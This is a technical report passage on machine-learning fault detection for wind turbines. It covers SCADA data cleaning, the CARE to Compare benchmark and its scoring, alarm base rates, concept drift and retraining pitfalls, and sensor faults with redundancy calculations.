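The data came without event logs for confidentiality reasons, so the researchers had to infer which records were abnormal. Their filters kept 31% of the data on average, but also removed normal operation at full power and in very light wind. This made sense for estimating lost energy, but a fault model trained on the remaining data would have no basis for judging a bearing at full power, where it works hardest.

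Automatic cleaning can fail when there are many abnormal records. Many filters assume that normal records lie close together and abnormal ones are scattered, but weeks of curtailment at one setting also form a dense cluster. *Clustering algorithms for multivariate wind farm SCADA data filtering* (Italiano, Pettas and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on three turbines at Lillgrund, an offshore farm in Sweden that had hosted trials of wake steering and deliberately reduced output. On one turbine, careful manual filtering kept 50% of the records. Two density-based filters kept 70% and 62% because they missed a large block of reduced-output operation. That block hardly showed in a plot of power against wind speed because the power loss was so small, and the researchers identified it from the blade pitch. Filter settings that worked on one turbine often failed on another.

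A farm that adopts wake steering will produce many more such records. The people who train the fault model would therefore also benefit from the log of commanded yaw offsets that an investigator would need after a failure.

Status labels help, but they can be wrong. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) presents a large public set of turbine data in which every record has a status code. Normal operation and idling count as normal, while reduced output, service and faults do not. At two of the three farms, the system often logged a status only when it changed, so a brief communication error could leave the wrong label in place. The operator of those farms had also replaced missing values with zeros. Gück and colleagues therefore advise users to check wind speed and power as well, and they removed records with good wind and almost no power when training their own model.

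### Ten-minute averages and vibration monitoring

Some turbines also have vibration sensors on the drivetrain. A damaged bearing produces a small shock each time a rolling element passes the defect, many times a second. A sensor that takes 10,000 readings a second collects six million in ten minutes, and reducing them to a single average removes the timing of the shocks, which identifies the defect. Murgia and colleagues write that vibration data is powerful for diagnosis when sampled at least dozens of times a second, but that ten-minute averages of it mean little.

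Averaging preserves temperature signals much better, but temperature rises only once the damage produces noticeable heat, which is why many engineers regard SCADA data as a late warning. In the Italian results, the warning for gearbox bearings came months ahead, which counts against that view. The results for the generator bearing support it, and Murgia and colleagues say that engineers often also use vibration or electrical current to monitor that bearing.

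Cost and coverage often determine whether an owner uses SCADA or vibration data. Nearly every turbine already records SCADA data, while vibration systems cost extra and cover only selected components. An owner who has both can use the temperature model to monitor the whole fleet and the vibration data to check a suspect bearing before anyone climbs the tower. A person still has to decide how to respond to a flag from either source.

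### CARE to Compare

Most published fault detectors are hard to compare because each team tests on its own private data and often reports only a few successes. The dataset from Gück and colleagues was meant to fix this. Its 95 cases come from 36 turbines at one onshore farm in Portugal and two offshore farms in Germany. Each case has a year of training data followed by 4 to 98 days of test data. In the original release, 44 test periods led up to a fault and 51 were healthy.

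The detector raises an alarm only if flagged records persist long enough for a counter to reach 72. The counter rises by one for each ten-minute record the model flags and falls by one for each unflagged record, but never below zero. Records in which the turbine's status is already abnormal don't change the counter. Reaching 72 takes 12 hours if the model flags every record and 60 hours if it flags six in ten. If the model flags fewer than half, the counter will probably never reach 72.

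The CARE score has four parts:

- Coverage (C) measures how well the flagged records match the periods leading up to faults.
- Accuracy (A) is the share of records in healthy cases that the detector leaves unflagged.
- Reliability (R) compares whole cases, after the persistence rule, and so counts missed faults and false alarms.
- Earliness (E) is the weighted share of pre-fault records that the detector flags. Records in the first half of the period count fully, and the weight then falls to zero at the fault.

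The overall score is

CARE = (C + R + E + 2A)/5.

It drops to zero if the detector finds no faults at all, and equals A if A is below one half. Coverage and reliability both use the same formula:

F = 1.25·TP / (1.25·TP + 0.25·FN + FP),

where TP counts correct detections, FN missed faults and FP false alarms. In the denominator, a false alarm weighs four times as much as a missed fault, and the double weight on A favours quiet detectors further. This is reasonable for maintenance planning, since staff stop trusting a system that keeps raising false alarms. For a safety function the weighting would be the wrong way round.

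Flagging records at random scores 0.5 on this scale. The best detector Gück and colleagues tried scored 0.66. It was a neural network that rebuilds each record much as PCA does.

### Results on 13 unseen turbines

Liu and colleagues ran the most careful public test so far on this data. Their preprint is dated 31 August 2026, and a revised version is still under review at *Wind Energy Science*. They used a later release of the dataset, with 45 fault cases and 50 healthy ones. They first set aside 13 turbines, with 18 fault cases and 19 healthy ones, for the final test. They then compared 100 combinations of methods and settings on the other 23 turbines and tested only the best-scoring one on the 13. The model trained on each test turbine's own earlier healthy data, as it would on a working farm, so the test does not show how well it works on turbines without a history.

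They chose PCA with α = 0.005 and compared it mainly with an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats records as unusual if they separate quickly from the rest. The fixed version of the isolation forest assumes 9% of the records are abnormal.

| Method | Faults detected, of 18 | False alarms, in 19 healthy cases | CARE-style score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
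| PCA, threshold from a later block (chosen) | 5 | 4 | 0.506 (0.378–0.632) |
| Isolation forest, fixed | 13 | 17 | 0.252 (0.098–0.425) |
| Isolation forest, tuned | 12 | 9 | 0.542 (0.430–0.661) |
| Isolation forest, threshold from a later block | 7 | 6 | 0.502 (0.395–0.603) |
| PCA, threshold from its own fitting data | 13 | 12 | 0.420 (0.223–0.594) |
| Average of the three largest deviations | 7 | 4 | 0.544 (0.423–0.659) |
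| Physics-based residuals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chosen method raised 4 false alarms, compared with 17 for the fixed isolation forest, but it also detected fewer faults, 5 instead of 13. The estimated difference in score was 0.249, with a 95% interval of 0.026 to 0.466, so the improvement is probably real but could be tiny. The improvement came almost entirely from accuracy on healthy data, which rose from 0.252 to 0.865. The two detectors had nearly identical reliability scores, 0.463 and 0.471, although one missed most of the faults and the other raised an alarm on almost every healthy turbine.

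The method showed no clear advantage over better-tuned competitors. The interval for the difference runs from −0.188 to 0.080 against the tuned isolation forest, and from −0.092 to 0.083 against the isolation forest with a separately calibrated threshold. Both intervals include zero, so the test did not separate the methods, but they are too wide to prove that the methods perform equally well. Replacing the rounding rule in the threshold formula with an ordinary percentile produced exactly the same alarms, because the two rules give almost the same threshold when there are thousands of calibration scores. Setting the threshold from the fitting data instead of a separate, later block of data tripled the false alarms.

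The physics-based variant, which predicted temperatures and power from other signals, detected no faults. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have treated gradual damage as normal. They used the previous temperature reading as an input, so a bearing that warms slowly would raise the prediction along with the measurement.

Results also differed between farms. The chosen detector found none of the five faults at the Portuguese farm, one of two at the first German farm and four of eleven at the second. All four false alarms came from the second German farm, where the model flagged 19% of healthy records. Across all healthy cases, it flagged an average of 13.5% of records, 27 times the 0.5% the threshold was meant to allow. The threshold formula works only if later healthy data resembles the calibration data, but turbine data often changes after training, as the next section explains.

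When the detector flagged a developing fault, the first flag came a median of 18 days ahead. This median is based on only five cases and excludes faults the detector never flagged. The lead time is also measured from the first flagged record, which may never have led to a full alarm.

### How many alarms are real

In the test, 5 of the chosen detector's 9 alarms were real. The ratio would be much worse on a working farm, because about half of the test cases contained a fault, whereas most turbines are healthy most of the time.

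Assume that 2% of monitored periods contain a developing fault. This is an illustrative figure, not a measured one. Among 1,000 periods, 20 then contain a fault and 980 do not. At the test's detection rate of 5 in 18, the detector finds 5.6 of the 20. At its false-alarm rate of 4 in 19, it raises 206 alarms in the healthy periods. In general, with a fault share π, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

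share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Here 2.6% of alarms would be real, or about one in 38. The two rates come from small samples. Simple 95% ranges, which ignore that some turbines supplied several cases, run from about 10% to 53% for detection and from 6% to 46% for false alarms. Even at the favourable end of both ranges, only one alarm in seven would be real. At the original rates, one alarm in eight would be real if 10% of periods contained a fault. Choosing another method from the table does not solve the problem, because at a 2% fault share the methods that raise any alarms produce 28 to 62 alarms for each real one.

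These odds may still be workable for maintenance. If checking an alarm takes an analyst ten minutes with the temperature plots, 38 checks take a little over six hours, which is worthwhile if it saves a gearbox. If every alarm requires a boat trip and a climb, the system costs far more and exposes technicians to extra risk. A later part of this report covers how well staff keep checking when nearly every alarm is false.

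The owner learns even less from a period without an alarm. In the example, 788 of the 1,000 periods pass without an alarm, and 14 of those contain a fault. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance of a fault only from 2% to 1.8%.

### Why the 12-hour rule suits maintenance but not protection

For a bearing that heats up over weeks, waiting 12 hours before raising an alarm loses almost no warning time and avoids many brief false alarms. Gück and colleagues chose this 72-step threshold because it suited the cases in their dataset, and they recommend a lower one for shorter events.

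Protection has to work within seconds, so a detector with a 12-hour rule would respond hours too late. Without the rule, it would still be too slow, because it would have to wait for the next ten-minute average. It would also raise far more false alarms, each of which could trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. A fault model's success in planning repairs is therefore not evidence that the turbine can stop safely in an emergency.

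### Monitoring added to inspections and monitoring that replaces them

The same detector can be harmless or dangerous, depending on whether technicians keep inspecting the turbine as before. If they do, a missed fault leaves the plant no worse off than without the detector, and even 5 detections in 18 are a gain, provided the false alarms don't take people away from the inspections.

If the owner uses the detector to justify fewer inspections, a missed fault in a part that keeps a blade attached or the rotor under control can become a safety failure.

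Suppose technicians inspect a component every six months and find every fault. A fault that starts at a random time then goes undetected for three months on average. If the owner installs a detector and moves to yearly inspections, the average delay for faults the detector misses is six months. A detector that immediately finds 5 of 18 faults would bring the average delay over all faults to 4.3 months, which is worse than under the old schedule. It would have to catch at least half of the faults to match that schedule. The fixed isolation forest, which caught 13 of 18, would reduce the average delay to 1.7 months. But it also raised an alarm in 17 of 19 healthy cases, so following up its alarms would mean inspecting nearly every turbine anyway.

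The average also doesn't show which faults the detector misses. A crack that neither heats anything nor reduces power may not show up in ten-minute data. At the Portuguese farm, the chosen detector missed every fault in the test. An owner who wants to inspect a blade root less often therefore needs detection results for blade roots on that type of turbine. The detector would have to catch 29 such faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. The whole test on 13 turbines contained only 18 faults of all kinds.

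Owners can drift from using a detector as an extra check to relying on it in place of some inspections, without deciding to. For example, an owner installs a detector as an extra check, has a year with no confirmed faults, and then cuts the inspection budget. The software has not changed, but relying on it now requires much stronger evidence than it did at installation.

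## When operating conditions move away from the training data

Distribution shift is the most likely reason the detector chosen for the test on 13 turbines flagged far more healthy records than its threshold should have allowed.

The mildest kind of shift is new inputs. A model trained from April to September has no data on cold gearbox oil, so its January predictions are extrapolations. The turbine itself has not changed, and a full year of data usually solves the problem, except for rare events such as an extreme storm. (A later section covers learned controllers that hand over to a fallback when their inputs look unfamiliar.)

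A change in the relation between inputs and outputs is harder to deal with. After a blade retrofit, a turbine makes more power in the same wind. After a control software update, it may pitch its blades earlier, and as the leading edges erode, it loses a little power every year. The inputs still resemble the training data, but the model's predictions are wrong. Engineers call this concept drift. In *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance*, Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas (2021) warn that it can degrade any of the usual normal-behaviour models.

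The mix of faults can also change while healthy operation stays the same. Suppose a detector finds 80% of gearbox faults and 20% of generator faults. If three-quarters of faults are in the gearbox, it finds 65% of all faults. If the proportions reverse as the farm ages, it finds 35%. Checks on healthy data would not reveal the drop, and confirmed faults are so rare that the owner might need years to notice it.

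### How often turbines change

*Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring* (Letzgus, 2020) examined 600 signals, mostly temperatures and oil pressures, recorded over about two and a half years from 33 turbines, all less than five years old. A third of the signals, and more than half of the gearbox signals, contained at least one change point, a moment when the signal's behaviour shifts. Some changes came from failing sensors or parts, and others from maintenance. On one turbine, a gearbox bearing ran hotter after technicians replaced a cooling fluid during a scheduled service.

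Letzgus had log files and notes on major maintenance, but still found the changes by inspecting every signal by eye and comparing it with the same signal on at least five neighbouring turbines.

### Known change points at Hill of Towie

Hill of Towie, the Scottish site where RES ran its wake-steering trial, is one of the few wind farms whose upgrade dates are public. RES's *Hill of Towie wind farm open dataset* contains ten-minute records and alarm logs from 21 turbines for January 2016 to April 2026. In that period the farm received three upgrades: AeroUp, a blade retrofit; TuneUp, an adjustment to the turbines' control; and Dynamic Yaw, the product used in the wake-steering trial.

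| Date | Change | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2021 | AeroUp test installation | 1 |
| 14 July 2022 to 26 May 2023 | AeroUp rollout | The other 20 |
| 14 March to end of August 2024 | TuneUp trial | 9, one of them from 2 May |
| January 2025 | TuneUp rollout | All 21 |
| 7 January to end of April 2026 | Dynamic Yaw, alternately on and off | 13 |

The list of upgrades published with the dataset omits the January 2025 rollout, which appears in the slides *Validating wake steering with open data* (Clerc, Torner and colleagues, 2026). An analyst who had only the dataset's list could assume nothing changed in 2025 and train a model on data from both before and after the rollout.

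According to RES's *Open-source dataset and AEP validation from a real world case study*, AeroUp raised annual energy by 4.3% (90% interval 3.3% to 5.3%) and TuneUp by 1.1% (0.2% to 2.0%). Even gains this small can hide a fault from a model trained before the retrofit. For example, a turbine that made 1,000 kW in a given wind might now make 1,043 kW. A fault that cut its power by 4% would bring output down to 1,001 kW, and the model would classify the turbine as healthy.

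Clerc and colleagues found that with Dynamic Yaw, the steering turbines yawed 35% more in the wind directions where steering took place. A model of yaw-motor activity trained in 2025 could flag this increase as a developing fault.

Because the AeroUp rollout was staggered, analysts could compare turbines with and without the retrofit in the same weather for more than a year. *A Case Study of Space-time Performance Comparison of Wind Turbines* (2020) describes a farm of 66 turbines where three technical upgrades were each applied uniformly to every turbine, leaving no unmodified neighbours for comparison. The nature of those upgrades is also confidential.

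### Moving a model to another turbine

A new turbine has no operating data, so owners would like to reuse a model from an older one. A model trained on a 3 MW turbine predicts 3 MW in a strong wind, so a healthy 2 MW turbine would appear to be missing a third of its power. Differences in gearbox, cooling, control settings and local weather cause similar errors that are harder to spot.

Jonas and Meyer (2025), in *Fault Detection in New Wind Turbines with Limited Data*, measured the problem on seven turbines from seven farms. One manufacturer had made them all, but they differed in model and power rating. The normal-behaviour model was a neural network that rebuilds 12-hour stretches of 11 signals. The researchers pretended that one turbine was new by withholding most of its history. They then compared the anomalies flagged by each data-poor model with those flagged by a model trained on the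 turbine's full history, using

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts stretches that both models flag, FP those that only the data-poor model flags, and FN those that only the full model flags. If each model flags 100 stretches and they agree on 51, F1 is 51%.

The study also tested two ways to reuse a model trained on another turbine. Fine-tuning trains that model further on the new turbine's few weeks of data. Domain mapping leaves the model unchanged and trains a second network to translate the new turbine's signals into what the other turbine would have recorded.

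| Data from the new turbine | F1 with that data alone | Change with fine-tuning, points | Change with domain mapping, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 84.3% | −9.8 | −5.2 |
| 1 month | 64.1% | +4.7 | +10.3 |
| 2 weeks | 51.3% | +9.3 | +16.8 |
| 1 week | 33.6% | +10.8 | +15.2 |

The F1 column shows averages over six turbines, and the changes are averages over 28 turbine pairs. On average, borrowing from another turbine raises F1 while data is scarce and lowers it once the new turbine has two months of its own data. Some pairs did much worse than average. For one pair with two weeks of data, fine-tuning cut F1 by 40.9 points and mapping cut it by 31.1. Jonas and Meyer note that an owner could not tell in advance which method would suit a given pair, because finding out would require data that the new turbine lacks.

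Domain mapping can hide faults, because a network trained only to produce realistic signals can translate a faulty turbine's data into a healthy turbine's data. The researchers therefore penalised the network if a signal translated there and back did not return to roughly its original form, or if an idle turbine came out as a running one. These penalties make the problem less likely but don't rule it out. The F1 scores can't show whether faults were hidden, since they measure agreement with another model rather than detection of confirmed faults.

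*Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* (2024) reports more encouraging results. In its tests, a model from another turbine, with only the alarm threshold reset, could match or beat a model trained on a full year of the target turbine's own data. Jonas and Meyer deliberately paired turbines of different types, which is probably a harder task.

Distance is a poor guide to how similar turbines are. In *Domain-Adapted Power Curve for Cross-Farm Applications* (2026), power models taken from the nearest turbines performed 10% to 13% worse than the comparison method. The test only simulated a move between farms, using two groups of turbines about 2 km apart on one site.

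How well a model transfers also depends on what it has to recognise. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) uses ten datasets from rotating machines, each time training on nine and testing on the tenth. The model identified the correct condition less than half the time on every dataset except one, where it reached 63%. Accuracy was generally between 60% and 90% when it only had to separate healthy from faulty. By contrast, the classifiers in *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026) stayed above 99% on unseen turbines and farms without retraining. They judge whether a vibration recording is usable, and a corrupted recording probably looks much the same on any machine. Learned controllers can also transfer poorly. In *WFCRL*, wake-steering policies transferred to a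 more detailed simulator ended with an average gain of 0%.

### Detecting drift

A drift detector compares recent data with older data, and the choice of data determines which changes it can detect. Comparing inputs, such as wind speeds and outside temperatures, reveals an unusual season. It doesn't reveal a blade retrofit, but comparing a model's residuals can.

Tveten and Stakkeland (2024), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, built such a detector for 45 electric motors on 15 ships. Their work concerns ordinary motor temperatures, so the reasoning carries over to turbines better than the numbers do. They had discovered that on several ships the residuals suddenly shifted, in one case by about −7°C, and traced the cause to maintenance that had changed the cooling. Their test computes

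C = √n × |r̄|,

where r̄ is the average residual over the last n minutes. The program tries several values of n, adds up the highest score from each temperature sensor, and declares a drift when the total passes a threshold. Because of the square root, a small shift has to last much longer than a large one to reach the same score. A 7°C shift that lasts an hour scores the same as a 0.5°C shift that lasts about eight days. Another common method, ADWIN, compares the average residual in two windows and adjusts their lengths as data arrives.

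After detecting a drift, the program corrects the residuals by a fixed amount without changing the prediction model. In tests with simulated overheating, when the motors' normal temperature rose, the correction reduced false alarms from 189 to 10 but increased the share of missed faults from 6.4% to 10.5%, probably because the uncorrected residuals were already partway to the alarm threshold. When the normal temperature fell, the correction reduced missed faults from 6.9% to 3.0%.

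A fixed alarm at 130°C caught every simulated fault with almost no false alarms, but it typically gave only 15 minutes' warning before failure. The corrected detector typically gave at least 42 minutes. The fixed alarm missed no faults because every simulated fault heats the motor to 145°C, which is above the alarm limit. Even so, a fixed limit has the advantage that model drift cannot affect it.

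The method separates drifts from faults by how long they last. Tveten and Stakkeland assume that overheating develops within hours and that anything lasting more than a day is a drift. This is reasonable for ship motors, but turbine bearings can degrade over months, and the method would treat such a slow fault as a drift. Letzgus writes that gradual changes in turbine signals are almost always related to faults, while abrupt ones may come from a fault or maintenance.

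The speed and direction of a shift give an analyst some clues to its cause. For example, a failing part is unlikely to make a machine run cooler overall. But these clues don't settle the cause, because a drift test measures only the size and duration of a shift, and different causes can produce the same shift. In the middle wind range, where power is proportional to the cube of wind speed, a turbine that produces 4.3% more power than predicted may have better blades, or an anemometer that has begun to read 1.4% low.

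Longer windows help with slow changes. Buchberg and Nielsen train a power model on one stable year, express each later year's errors as a percentage of actual power, and subtract the figure for the first year after training. This removes any constant bias in the model and most of the seasonal effect, but it gives only one result per year.

### How retraining can hide a failing bearing

The obvious response to drift is to refit the model on newer data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes between refitting on a fixed schedule and refitting when a detector finds drift, and between training on the full history and training on a sliding window of recent data. The choice matters a great deal for slow faults.

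Suppose a damaged bearing warms by 0.3°C a month, and the alarm triggers at 4.5°C above the predicted temperature. A fixed model, trained while the bearing was healthy, raises the alarm after 4.5/0.3 = 15 months.

Now suppose the operator refits the model every month on the latest three months. The average record in that window is a month and a half old, so right after a refit the bearing is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45°C above prediction. By the next refit the error has grown to 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75°C, and then it drops back to 0.45°C. The alarm never triggers, however hot the bearing becomes. In general, with a warming rate g, a window of W months and a refit every R months, the error levels off at no more than

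g × (W/2 + R).

With this schedule, only a bearing that warmed by at least 1.8°C a month could reach the threshold.

| Refitting policy | Alarm after | Bearing temperature above healthy level by then |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 months | 4.5°C |
| Yearly, on the latest 12 months | 21 months | 6.3°C |
| Monthly, on all data, starting with 12 healthy months | About 22 months | 6.5°C |
| Monthly, on the latest 3 months | Never | No limit |

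These figures ignore noise and assume that the bearing survives long enough. A real one might fail before 21 months.

To keep the program from adapting to a fault, Tveten and Stakkeland use a lag that leaves the newest data out of the correction, ideally for a period longer than any fault could last. For the bearing above, the alarm could trigger only if the operator left out more than the latest 12 months of data. With that lag, the model would also take over a year to adjust to an upgrade like AeroUp.

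### Why conformal thresholds lose their guarantee

The threshold described in the previous section, set by ranking the scores of healthy calibration data, is called a conformal threshold. It guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm if the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among them. In the earlier example with 6,000 calibration scores, only the top 30 of the 6,001 possible ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of flagging a healthy record is at most 30/6,001, just under the intended 0.5%.

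A turbine that changes over time breaks the assumption because later scores then tend to rank higher or lower than earlier ones. If healthy errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1°C, the 0.5% threshold is about 2.6°C. If a harmless change in cooling then raises all errors by 1°C, 5.8% of healthy records exceed the threshold. If it lowers them by 1°C, only about 0.02% do, and a fault has to raise the temperature by an extra 1°C for the model to flag it as readily as before.

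Liu and colleagues' detector missed every fault at the Portuguese farm and flagged only 0.1% of healthy records there, well below the intended rate. At the second German farm, it flagged far too many healthy records. They had fitted and calibrated each model on at most about four months of normal operation, too little to cover a year's weather. They also point out that neighbouring ten-minute records resemble each other, which violates exchangeability even on an unchanged turbine, and they claim no guarantee for their thresholds.

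Some newer methods keep adjusting the threshold so that the flagging rate stays near its target. In fault detection this recreates the retraining problem, because a slowly growing fault raises the scores and the threshold rises with them. Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms on healthy data, not missed faults.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a change log that records the date of every software version, recalibration, replaced part and retrofit for each turbine, so that an analyst who finds a shift can look for a known cause. Getting manufacturers, contractors and the owner's own staff to keep the log complete is evidently difficult, since even a carefully documented public dataset can omit a rollout. An entry in the log also doesn't prove that a shift is harmless, because the technician who changed the cooling fluid, for example, may have used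 the wrong one.

Automatic detection can fill some of the gaps. Letzgus's program correctly sorted more than 90% of signals into those with and without change points. When tuned to discard very little good data, it could remove the most severe 60% of the changes from training data, so a person would still have to find the subtler ones.

A frozen reference model protects against the failure in the bearing example. The operator keeps the original model and, after every refit, compares its predictions with the refitted model's for the same wind, power and outside temperature. With monthly refits, the predictions for the bearing would differ by more than 2°C in the ninth month, well before the fixed model's alarm. A 2°C limit is practical because each refit averages three months of data, which smooths out most of the noise. Every real upgrade also pushes the difference past the limit, and someone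 then has to investigate and decide whether to adopt a new reference. The comparison gives no protection if that person approves every request without looking.

Staged retraining means running a new model silently beside the old one, then using it on a few turbines before the rest. RES introduced its upgrades this way, testing AeroUp on one turbine for more than nine months before the rollout and TuneUp on nine turbines before all 21. For a fault model, the drawback is a period of weak monitoring after a major retrofit, when the old model is wrong and the new one has little data. In Jonas and Meyer's tests, the F1 score for one turbine was only 42% after six weeks but reached 94% after two months. During those weeks, the owner has to rely on fixed temperature limits and extra inspections.

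Requalification repeats the acceptance tests after each update to the turbine or the model. For a controller, these tests include load simulations like those RES ran when it designed its wake-steering strategy. If a manufacturer issues four software updates a year and each requalification takes a month, the owner cannot fully rely on the detector for a third of the year. Fault models are harder to requalify because an owner has few recorded faults to replay, and those come from the turbine as it was before the update. Simulated faults can partly make up for this. Adding a slow artificial warming to healthy bearing data takes little computing, and it would have shown that the model refitted each month never raises an alarm.

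## Sensor faults and corrupted measurements

A model's errors can change because a sensor is faulty, even though the turbine is running as before. A false reading can make a fault-detection model raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. It can also make a controller adjust the turbine incorrectly, because the controller responds to the measured wind, blade angle or rotor speed rather than the actual values.

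Conventional and learned controllers share this weakness, and most of the experiments below concern conventional ones.

### How faults appear in the data

Engineers usually classify sensor faults by their effect on the recorded signal, because a worn part, a loose plug and a coating of ice can all distort it in the same way.

| Fault | Wind vane | Pitch-angle sensor | Rotor-speed sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
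| Bias: a constant error | Turbine always faces to one side of the wind | One blade sits at a different angle from the others | Rotor runs too fast or too slow |
| Slow drift: an error that grows | Power falls gradually, as it would with worn blades | Imbalance builds up over months | Speed creeps away from its target |
| Frozen value | Turbine stops following the wind, or keeps turning because the reading never reaches zero | Actuator keeps pushing the blade toward an angle that the reading never shows | Controller does not respond when a gust accelerates the rotor |
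| Noise | Needless yawing | Wear on valves or motors | Jitter in torque and pitch |
| Dropout: missing readings | Turbine holds its last direction | Pitch loop loses its feedback | A gap recorded as zero looks like a stopped rotor |
| Wrong timestamp | Turbine turns to a wind that has passed | Corrections come late and the blade may oscillate | Corrections come late and speed may oscillate |

A sensor can also have a gain error, meaning it reports a fixed percentage of the true value, so the error grows with the reading.

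Dropouts are usually easy to detect, as are frozen values on signals that normally fluctuate. A frozen pitch angle reading is harder to detect because the blades normally stay near zero degrees throughout moderate winds. The fault may have no effect until the wind rises and the blades need to move. A small bias is even harder to detect because each reading looks plausible.

Wrong timestamps matter most when a program combines data from several turbines. If one turbine's clock is off by the time a gust takes to reach the next turbine, the gust can appear to hit both at once. A wake model fitted to those records will be wrong even though every reading is accurate.

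### A misaligned wind vane

The vane sits at the back of the nacelle and measures the angle between the wind and the direction the turbine faces. The yaw controller tries to keep this angle near zero. If the vane reads 10 degrees off, the controller holds the turbine 10 degrees out of the wind, and by the cosine-cubed rule the loss is

1 − cos³ 10° = 0.045, or 4.5% of power.

With an exponent of 2, the loss is 3.0%. For a 2.5 MW turbine, at the capacity factor and power price assumed earlier, a 4.5% loss costs about $13,800 a year. The true cost would be somewhat lower because a turbine in strong wind has surplus power to shed, although the uneven load on its blades continues.

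In *Data-driven yaw misalignment correction for utility-scale wind turbines*, Gao and Hong (2021) cite reported errors from a few degrees to as much as 35 degrees. An error of 35 degrees would reduce power by 45% under the same rule. Poor installation or calibration can cause these errors, and a vane can slip during years of operation. Regular inspections do not include the vane's alignment, because a technician has to check it by hand on top of the nacelle.

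A vane error causes a greater power loss during wake steering. If the controller commands an offset of 20 degrees, the front turbine loses 17% of its power. With a 10-degree vane error in the same direction, the real offset is 30 degrees and the loss is 35%. A software limit of 20 degrees would not prevent this if it relied on the same vane.

Operating data can reveal a misaligned wind vane without extra instruments. The wind direction fluctuates, so the turbine is nearly always a few degrees off the wind. It produces the most power when it faces the wind directly. If output peaks when the vane reads 8 degrees instead of zero, the vane is probably 8 degrees out. Small errors are hard to detect this way because a 2-degree error reduces power by only 0.2%, too little to distinguish from the scatter in the data.

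Gao and Hong improved on this method by setting known yaw errors on a 2.5 MW research turbine in Minnesota and fitting the exponent of the cosine rule to the results. They combined the correction for a constant error with a machine-learned forecast of short-term misalignment, which reduced the total yaw error by 71% on average. They tested only one turbine, so applying its exponent to a whole farm would assume that the other turbines respond in the same way.

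### A false pitch angle

On a large turbine, each blade has its own pitch actuator, often a hydraulic cylinder. The main controller sends a target angle, and an inner control loop moves the blade until the sensor reads that angle. If the sensor reads 7% low, the blade turns too far. For a target of 10 degrees, it stops at 10/0.93 ≈ 10.75 degrees, where the sensor reads 10.

The rotor-speed loop then partly hides the fault. The extra angle on one blade slows the rotor slightly, so the main controller reduces the target angle for all three. If torque changes in proportion to angle, the faulty blade ends up at about 10.5 degrees and the other two at about 9.75. Rotor speed and power look normal, but one blade catches less wind than the others, and the hub and tower carry an unbalanced load on every rotation.

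Dallabona, Blanke and Papageorgiou (2026), in *Nonlinear Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbine Pitch Systems*, reproduced this 7% error on a full-scale pitch system from a 3 MW turbine. The rig had no blade, so a second hydraulic cylinder applied loads computed by a simulator. The controllers tracked their targets about as well as in healthy operation according to the false sensor reading, and some appeared to do better, but the error measured against the real angle was much larger. An alarm based only on the difference between target and reading would therefore miss this fault.

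The researchers also simulated 25 faults, including leaks, friction and weak valves. They tested only conventional controllers, looking for one that could withstand faults without identifying them. Under most of these faults, their best design performed nearly as well as the standard industrial controller does without faults. Angle-sensor faults remained the most disruptive, and the researchers concluded that these need a method that actively finds and corrects them. That makes sense, because even a robust controller can't determine the true angle if the only measurement of it is wrong.

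### A false rotor speed

The torque law from the first section sets generator torque in proportion to the square of the measured rotor speed. If the sensor reads 5% low, torque is 0.95², or about 90%, of what it should be. The generator resists the rotor too little, and the rotor speeds up by roughly 3%. Liu, Brandetti and Mulders (2023), in *Sensor fault-tolerant control for wind turbines*, simulated the same 5% error on a 5 MW turbine with a more advanced torque controller. The rotor also ran slightly fast in their simulation, and power fell.

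In strong wind, a rotor speed sensor that reads 5% low is a safety problem. The pitch loop holds the measured speed at the rated value, so the real speed settles at 1/0.95 of rated, or 5.3% too high. The centrifugal pull on the blades grows with the square of speed, so it rises by 11%. If an overspeed limit of 110% used the same sensor, the rotor would reach 116% of rated speed before the limit triggered. A sensor that reads 5% high only wastes energy, because the rotor then runs slow.

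### Spare sensors and shared failures

The simplest check is a second sensor. If two sensors on the same blade differ by more than their normal noise, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Conventional turbines therefore tend to shut down when duplicate sensors disagree. With three sensors, one faulty sensor has little effect on the middle reading, so the controller can use that reading and keep the turbine running.

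Voting works well only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a probability p = 0.01 of failing during some period, and count the voted reading as wrong if at least two fail. With independent failures, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,400.

Suppose that 10% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three sensors, such as icing. The shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each sensor fails independently with a probability of 0.009, so two or more independent failures coincide with a probability of about 0.00024. The total probability that at least two sensors fail is about 0.00124, or 1 in 800, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of it.

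| Arrangement | Chance that the voted reading is wrong |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1.00% |
| Three sensors, no shared failures | 0.03% |
| Three sensors, 10% of failures shared | 0.12% |
| Five sensors, 10% of failures shared | 0.10% |
| Three sensors, 5% of failures shared | 0.08% |

Adding two more sensors barely reduces the risk, whereas keeping the original three and halving the portion of failures that share a cause cuts it by more than a third. Engineers call this portion the beta factor, and the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 gives a method for estimating it. The 10% used here is illustrative, and wind instruments at a site with frequent icing could have a much higher figure.

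Shared failures are also harder to notice. Three frozen vanes may agree, and a program that checks only for disagreement would miss the fault. Identical sensors from one supplier can share a design flaw, and a technician can give them all the same bias by aligning them to the same wrong mark. Mixing instrument types helps, since a heated ultrasonic sensor, for example, has no moving parts for ice to jam. Pooling readings across turbines, as RES did in its wake-steering trial, protects against one bad vane but not against weather that ices every vane on the site.

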